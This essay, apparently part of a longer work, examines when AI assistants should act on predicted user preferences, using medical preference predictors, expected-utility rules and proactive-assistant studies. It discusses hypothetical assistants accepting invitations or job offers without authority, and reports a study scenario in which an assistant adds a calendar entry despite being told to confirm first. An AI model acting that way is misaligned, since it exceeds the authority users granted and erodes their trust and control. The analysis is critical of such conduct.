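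In 2014 Annette Rid and Wendler argued for a patient preference predictor, a program that would estimate a patient's wishes from what similar people say they want. Critics objected that this does not respect the patient's autonomy. If 80% of people with a patient's age and background would refuse a ventilator, she might well refuse one too, but because of her religion or her memories of her mother's death, not because of a statistic about people her age. In 2022 E.J. Jardas, David Wasserman and Wendler replied that such objections are no reason to reject the predictor. Relatives also have to guess what the patient would want, and it is hard to see how a less accurate guess shows the patient more respect.

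In 2024, Brian Earp, Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues tried to answer the objection by proposing a personalized predictor. They would train a language model on material from the individual patient, such as earlier treatment decisions, so that its predictions reflected the patient's own values and reasons. They argued that such a predictor could be more accurate and more respectful.

Their proposal answers the complaint about group statistics better than it answers the complaint that nobody has made the choice, because a model imitating a patient's reasoning is not the same as the patient reasoning. The model might also give a confident answer where the patient had none, since years of emails and purchases may contain nothing about ventilators. Patients did not write those emails as medical instructions, and they might object to doctors using them that way.

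One response is to involve people while they can still decide for themselves. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), 15 participants trained an AI agent to represent them in planning their future care. Someone who trains such an agent, checks its answers and appoints it as a proxy has given it an authority that data alone could not. Another response is to leave the decision with surrogates and doctors. In an article by the journalist Stacey Kusterbeck, the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong suggests that they could consult an AI system's predictions and "give them some weight".

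The case for predicting an incapacitated patient's wishes doesn't apply to an ordinary user. The patient cannot choose, so a prediction takes no choice away from her, and the only alternatives are other people's guesses. If she wakes up and can think clearly, her doctors have to ask her, even if the predictor had been right 99% of the time. The user at five o'clock on Friday is only busy, so the assistant could send a message to ask.

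### Accuracy and authority

The case of the patient who wakes up shows that accuracy and authority are separate. A prediction is accurate if it matches what the person would choose. A helper has authority if the person or an accepted rule has given the helper the right to decide, as when the law appoints a relative.

Suppose you go on vacation and ask a neighbor to water your plants. The neighbor overwaters one and kills it, which is an honest mistake by someone who had your permission. Another neighbor, whom you never asked, climbs in through a window and waters the plants exactly as you would have wanted. You may be pleased about the plants and still object that this neighbor entered your home without asking. That you would have said yes is a much better excuse for entering if a pipe has burst and nobody can reach you.

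People have more reason to give authority to a helper who predicts them well, but even 99% accuracy doesn't give the helper authority by itself. Couples and close friends seldom ask each other for explicit permission, and a long record of welcome help works just as well if the person being helped noticed it and could easily have objected. We can't infer either condition from an assistant's record of uncorrected orders.

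Premise 1, that an aligned assistant does what the user prefers, requires the assistant to be right about the user's preferences but not to have the authority to act on them. If correctly predicting the user's choice is enough to satisfy this premise, an assistant can satisfy it while making a decision the user never gave it the right to make.

### A dinner, an invitation and a job offer

A woman on her way home orders her husband's usual noodles without calling him. She has the authority to do this because they have ordered for each other for years, and he can tell her tonight if he is tired of noodles. Choosing dinner himself would not settle anything about who he is, and a phone call might annoy him more than the wrong dish. The argument from the value of choosing has almost no force here. It would have little more force against an assistant he had told to do the same, provided he could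 change that instruction as easily as he can talk to his wife.

Accepting an invitation also affects the person who sent it. Suppose a friend, Sam, asks the user to dinner on Saturday, and the assistant correctly predicts that the user would say yes and accepts. The user is free and will enjoy the evening. But Sam probably takes the reply to mean that the user thought about the invitation and wants to come, when the user hasn't seen it yet. Sam may also start cooking because of a promise the user never made.

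The user's permission solves part of this problem. A user who has said "accept anything from Sam" is bound by the reply, and the instruction arguably expresses more affection than a single yes would. Sam could still be hurt to learn that software had answered. The argument about choosing places the value of a choice with the person who makes it, but here the choice also has value for the person waiting for the answer, who never agreed to the arrangement. Colleagues arranging a routine meeting are unlikely to care. With a friend, the user can avoid most of the problem by taking a few seconds to read a draft before sending it.

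Finally, suppose the assistant accepts a job offer for a user who was torn between taking it and staying put, and who would have accepted after a week of thought. The defense of anticipation is weak here, because a week is short compared with years in a job and the choice plainly matters to the user. If the two jobs were on a par, the user has also lost the chance to decide which kind of working life to commit to before the offer was accepted. They must now answer to a new employer, and perhaps to a family that has to move, for a decision they did not make.

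Part of the objection applies even when the choice is easy. Suppose the user has wanted this job for ten years and would have accepted within a minute. They committed to it long ago, and the prediction was about as safe as predictions get. Most people would still be alarmed to find that an assistant had accepted for them, because they had never given it the right to.

If the user had told the assistant to accept any offer from this company above a certain salary, it would have had the right to accept one. A user who can't decide could also tell the assistant to pick one of the two jobs. Chang might say that this person is drifting and has passed up a chance to commit. But the assistant would have the authority to pick, and no prediction could make its pick more correct, because the user had not leaned either way.

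## When an assistant should act, ask or wait

An assistant with permission to order dinner still has to decide each Friday whether to order, ask or leave the user alone. The standard method for deciding this comes from *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), by the computer scientist Eric Horvitz. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read each email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar with the details filled in.

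### Horvitz's rule

Horvitz's rule is to pick the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible results, weighted by how likely each one is. If p is the probability that the user wants the action, then

Value of acting = p × (value of a wanted action) + (1 − p) × (value of an unwanted action)

The formulas for waiting and asking have the same form. Acting is usually best when p is high, waiting when p is low, and asking when p is in between. The cutoffs depend on the situation. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so acting then requires a higher p. When the user is in a hurry, missing a chance to help does more harm, so a lower p is enough.

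In the dinner example, suppose a right order is worth 10 points to the user and a wrong one −20. Asking always leads to the right order, but the interruption subtracts 4 points.

Value of acting = 10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20

Value of asking = 10 − 4 = 6

Acting is better only if p is above 26/30, or about 0.87. The user who would choose restaurant A on 60 of 100 Fridays if left alone has a log with 90 orders from A, because they rarely corrected the assistant.

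| Source of p | p | Value of acting | Value of asking | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's log | 0.90 | 7 | 6 | Act |
| The user's undisturbed choices | 0.60 | −2 | 6 | Ask |

An assistant that takes p from the log will order every Friday and expect 7 points each time. The user gets −2 on average, 8 points less than if the assistant had asked.

Waiting can be better than either acting or asking. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of the field, that an assistant that stays silent can still step in later, when it knows more. If the user opens the food app at six, already thinking about dinner, asking then might subtract 1 point instead of 4. Waiting would then be worth 9 points, and ordering at five would make sense only if p is above about 0.97. The advantage of waiting shrinks if the restaurants fill up by six or the user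 tends to forget to eat.

Tang and colleagues also keep permission out of the calculation. An assistant without permission to place orders may ask for it but may not order, however high p is. In their model, permission changes only when the user verifiably grants, alters or withdraws it, so the assistant would not gain permission even if the user left a hundred dinners uncorrected.

### What counts as a right order

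To use the rule, a developer has to decide what p is the probability of. The answer was fairly clear for LookOut, because the system could detect whether the user opened the calendar soon after reading a message. There may be no comparable fact about A and B at five o'clock on Friday.

If a right order is one the user would have chosen, p is 0.60 and the assistant should ask. If it is one the user will accept, the log's figure of 0.90 is accurate and the assistant should act.

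The two definitions disagree about the 30 Fridays on which the user would have chosen B but ate A's food without objecting. Let x be the value of such a dinner. If the 10 orders that the user corrected still count as −20 each, the average value of acting is

0.6 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) + 0.3x = 4 + 0.3x

Counting acceptance as success sets x at 10, while counting only the user's own choice sets it at −20. Both values are extreme. Acting is better than asking if x is above about 6.7, which means that food from A, on a night when the user would have picked B, is worth at least two-thirds as much as the right dinner. That could easily be true for someone who likes both restaurants, and even more easily for someone who had not formed a preference between them. It would be false for a user who ate the food only because they missed the notice. The log doesn't show x, because it records all 30 dinners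 in the same way.

### Preparing and undoing

Developers can also give the assistant another option, such as preparing an order without placing it. This helps a user who has no preference yet, because the user can still form one. It also keeps the log accurate, since every order in it is one the user chose to place. For uncertain cases, Horvitz similarly recommended "doing less" but doing it correctly. When LookOut couldn't work out the exact time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week instead of guessing.

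People seem to like this kind of help. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do et al., 2026) reports a study in which 30 people judged written scenarios about AI assistants. Participants were willing to accept correct help only 26.7% of the time when it competed with what the user was doing. They were willing to accept help 97.8% of the time when the assistant worked overnight, even though the result needed correcting in the morning. However, they were judging imagined situations, which mostly involved useful work rather than matters of taste. Preparation also saves less effort than acting, because the user still has to choose and order. And the assistant has read personal data and used computing power for dinners that may never happen.

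Making an order easy to undo reduces the damage from a wrong prediction, but only if users do undo it. Suppose that switching from A to B takes one tap, so that a corrected order is worth 5 points, while an unwanted dinner that the user fails to correct is still worth −20. If the user would choose A 60% of the time and corrects a share c of the unwanted orders, then

Value of acting = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (5c − 20(1 − c)) = 10c − 2

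Acting beats asking only if the user corrects more than 80% of the unwanted orders. The user in the log corrected 25%, and at that rate acting is worth half a point. A cancel button that few people use therefore does little for the user, though it may reassure the developer. To have a real chance to object, the user needs a notice they will see, enough time to respond, and the alternative on the same screen.

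Reversible orders help least when a user has no preference yet, because the assistant orders the food before they have compared anything. They improve the record only to the extent that users object. They may also reduce trust. In one of Oh and colleagues' scenarios, a user taking a language class has told the assistant to confirm before adding anything to the calendar, but it adds a review session without asking. The session suits the user and would be easy to delete. Across such scenarios, trust fell by 1.86 points on a five-point scale after the first action that ignored the user's wishes, even though the outcomes were correct. When an assistant went back to asking, participants rated that behavior as appropriate (4.71), but their trust recovered only to 3.43, compared with 4.43 at the start.

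### Asking about goals and showing alternatives

The calculation so far applies to questions that reveal the right order. A perfect answer is worth 30(1 − p) points more than ordering from A straight away. That is 12 points when p is 0.60 and 3 when p is 0.90, so if asking loses 4 points, it is worthwhile only when p is 0.60. Tang and colleagues add that a question provides useful information only if some answer would change what the assistant does next.

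But asking about a preference can also shape it. "Shall I order from A?", "A or B?" and "What do you feel like?" might get three different answers from a user who hasn't decided. The rule would count all three answers as right and award 10 points for each, so a developer can't use it to choose between the questions.

When a user has no preference yet between A and B, the assistant can ask about goals, such as how soon the user wants to eat and whether they want something spicy. The user may be able to answer these questions easily, and answering them is a start on forming a preference. This approach takes more questions, though, and if the user wants spicy food quickly, the assistant still has to decide which goal matters more or ask again. The questions also aren't neutral, since query theory predicts that asking about delivery time first would favor B.

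Another remedy is to show alternatives before the predicted favorite, so an assistant that expects the user to choose A shows B first. This is meant to keep the prediction from changing the preference, and it also gives an undecided user something to compare. The support for it comes from Hoch's experiments on the order in which people consider reasons, not from tests of assistants. If order matters as much as those experiments suggest, showing B first could push users toward B. Randomizing the order would favor each option equally often, but the order would still influence each choice. Either way, the user has more to read, which is a drawback for someone who just wants the usual.

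People without a preference are often the ones who want suggestions, so they may not welcome an assistant that holds back more. A participant in the interviews for *Sensible Agent* (2025), a design for assistants in augmented-reality glasses, said, "Sometimes, I don't even know what's possible to ask". Participants also wanted suggestions in unfamiliar places, and some asked for varied ones. Several options would suit them better than silence or a single confident guess.

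### Leaving some Fridays alone

An assistant can find out what a user would choose unaided by leaving them alone on random Fridays. This mainly corrects a distorted record. An error as large as the one in the example would soon show up, because a user who would choose A 60% of the time, rather than at the log's rate of 0.90, has only about a 5% chance of choosing it on nine or more of ten free Fridays.

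Suppose a free Friday is worth 6 points to the user, the same as being asked. If the log is right, the user loses 1 point on each free Friday compared with an automatic order, or 10 points over ten Fridays. If the log is wrong, the user loses 8 points on every automatic order. Ten free Fridays therefore lose the user fewer points than two mistaken orders, so even a developer who is fairly confident in the log should try them. The user should know about the arrangement in advance so that they don't wait for a dinner that nobody ordered.

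Tang and colleagues explain why the free evenings have to be random and why the assistant should record how likely it was to act. Suppose it leaves the user alone on one Friday in ten. To estimate what would happen if it never ordered, each free Friday gets the weight

(chance of no order under the new policy) / (chance of no order under the old one) = 1 / 0.1 = 10

If the assistant always orders, the denominator is zero, and no amount of logged data can show what happens when it doesn't order. The simple weighting also assumes that one Friday's order doesn't affect the next Friday's choice. If it does, the calculation has to use whole sequences of Fridays.

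Free Fridays alone can't show whether A's cooking has changed the user's preference, or whether the user had a ranking at five o'clock.

### Tests of proactive assistants

Most tests from 2025 and 2026 measure whether an assistant's help was useful and well timed. In *HALO*, Pei, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 20 annotators judge 8,000 responses by ten AI models to invented everyday situations. The annotators counted silence as acceptable when nothing needed doing. They accepted 73% of the responses from the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Of the responses they rejected across all ten models, 61% came too early or went too far.

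A comparison within one model family shows how an assistant can do worse by intervening too often. In 623 situations that both models faced, Gemini 3.1 Pro stepped in 29 percentage points more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but annotators accepted its responses 15 points less often. Its extra help raised its acceptance rate by about 6 points, but acting when it should have stayed quiet lowered the rate by about 21. The models also differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that intervening less would improve an assistant. The annotators were also judging on behalf of fictional people, and Pei and colleagues acknowledge that their test leaves out users' own responses and the effects of repeated interventions.

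Many other tests also use invented users or situations. *ProactBench* (2026) scores how an assistant responds to needs that a user has implied but not stated, using criteria fixed before the assistant answers. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) tests an assistant that can only observe and make proposals until a simulated user accepts one, and *AutoBuddy* (2026) tests whether always-on agents can find and carry out tasks in a simulated workplace. *Beyond Reactivity* (2025) explains that tests rely on generated data because long personal records raise privacy concerns and take a lot of work to label.

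Studies with real people usually measure efficiency or satisfaction. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), a five-day field study, programmers spent an average of 45 seconds interpreting suggestions in chats the AI started and 101 seconds in chats they started themselves. But the AI-initiated chats more often contained ready-made code changes, which are quicker to assess than examples. In *ProAgent* (2025), users rated whether the assistant's help was timely and useful, but 90% of them had never used a proactive assistant before, so their ratings may partly reflect the novelty.

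Three studies come closer to the user's own choices. *ProAgentBench* (2026) uses more than 500 hours of real computer activity, but Tang and colleagues note that it treats the moment someone turned to an AI model as the moment they needed help. It therefore counts anyone who needed help but didn't ask as not needing any.

*In-Browser Agents for Search Assistance* (2026) compared one week without suggestions to two weeks with them. With suggestions, people typed longer queries (4.1 terms instead of 3.5) and entered fewer per session (5.2 instead of 6.8). They accepted 36.4% of the suggestions. The paper treats this low acceptance rate as a sign that users kept control. It may be, but the experiments with biased writing assistants found that suggestions can also influence people who reject them. Some of the change in how people searched could have come from practice, and the comparison doesn't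 show whether the suggestions matched what they would have searched for anyway.

*FingerTip 20K* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test to the Friday example. For a month, 95 people wrote down what they wanted to do on their phones before doing it, producing 21,437 records. Models then tried to predict these intentions from the time, the place, the person's history and the first few screens. The best model succeeded 12.8% of the time, compared with 30.3% for people who tried the same task. The models date from early 2025, so they may have caught up with people since. No assistant acted, so none could have influenced the intentions. But participants made a record only when they already had an intention, and writing it down may have made it firmer, so the test leaves out the users that premise 2 describes.

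None of these tests compared an assistant's action with what the user would have chosen without it. Nobody can observe both at once, so the comparison requires randomly assigning the assistant to act on some occasions and stay silent on others. Tang and colleagues reviewed 13 tests and related studies. Eleven recorded no outcomes for human users, and none could show whether people were better off in the long run with an assistant's interventions than without them.

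### Simulated users

Simulated users would make such comparisons easier, since the same Friday can be run twice, but the designer usually sets their preferences before the test begins. Qin, Ban and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Human-Aware Robot Policies for Adaptive Assistance*, tested robots that feed and wash people on simulated users who cared to different degrees about spills and excessive force. The robot had to infer these weights from behavior, without asking. That is a sensible test for a preference about being hurt, but using the same design for dinner would assume that premise 2 is false, because every simulated user would have a ranking from the start.

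Simulated users also behave differently from people who have clear goals. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 language models with 451 people, all playing customers in 165 service tasks. On a scale of resemblance to people from 0 to 100, the best model scored 76, while different groups of people scored 93 when compared with each other. The models were too cooperative, gave too much information at once and showed little real uncertainty. When an agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly instead of complaining. Such simulated users would be a poor guide to how often people cancel a dinner. The human participants were acting out goals that the researchers had given them, so the comparison does not show how closely the models resemble people who have yet to decide.

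In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success rate also varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. In Oh and colleagues' simulations, AI judges rated Claude Opus 5 highly on trust, including 4.72 out of 5 for being understandable, although it took the amount of initiative the user wanted only 52% of the time. Their human participants, by contrast, lost trust after a single such mismatch.

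A designer could leave the preference out and let the language model choose. Its choices would then depend on context, as people's do, but perhaps for different reasons. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) tested 12 models on choices between standard and premium products. The average model was more than twice as likely to pick the premium product when the description presented the purchase as a pleasure rather than a practical matter. People shift in the same direction. According to the theory that Sun and colleagues tested, they do so because they pay more attention to quality and less to price, but only 26% of the combinations of model and description showed both changes.

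This limits what developers can learn about the remedies from simulated users. Suppose simulated users choose A less often when the assistant asks about delivery time first. Real users might do the same, but if the models weigh speed and spice differently from people, the simulation could get the size of the effect wrong, as well as its direction for restaurants with other prices or waiting times. Developers can reasonably use simulated users to check whether an assistant follows a spending limit or finds a need written into the scenario. To learn what an undecided person would have ordered, they need real people and some Fridays when the assistant does nothing.
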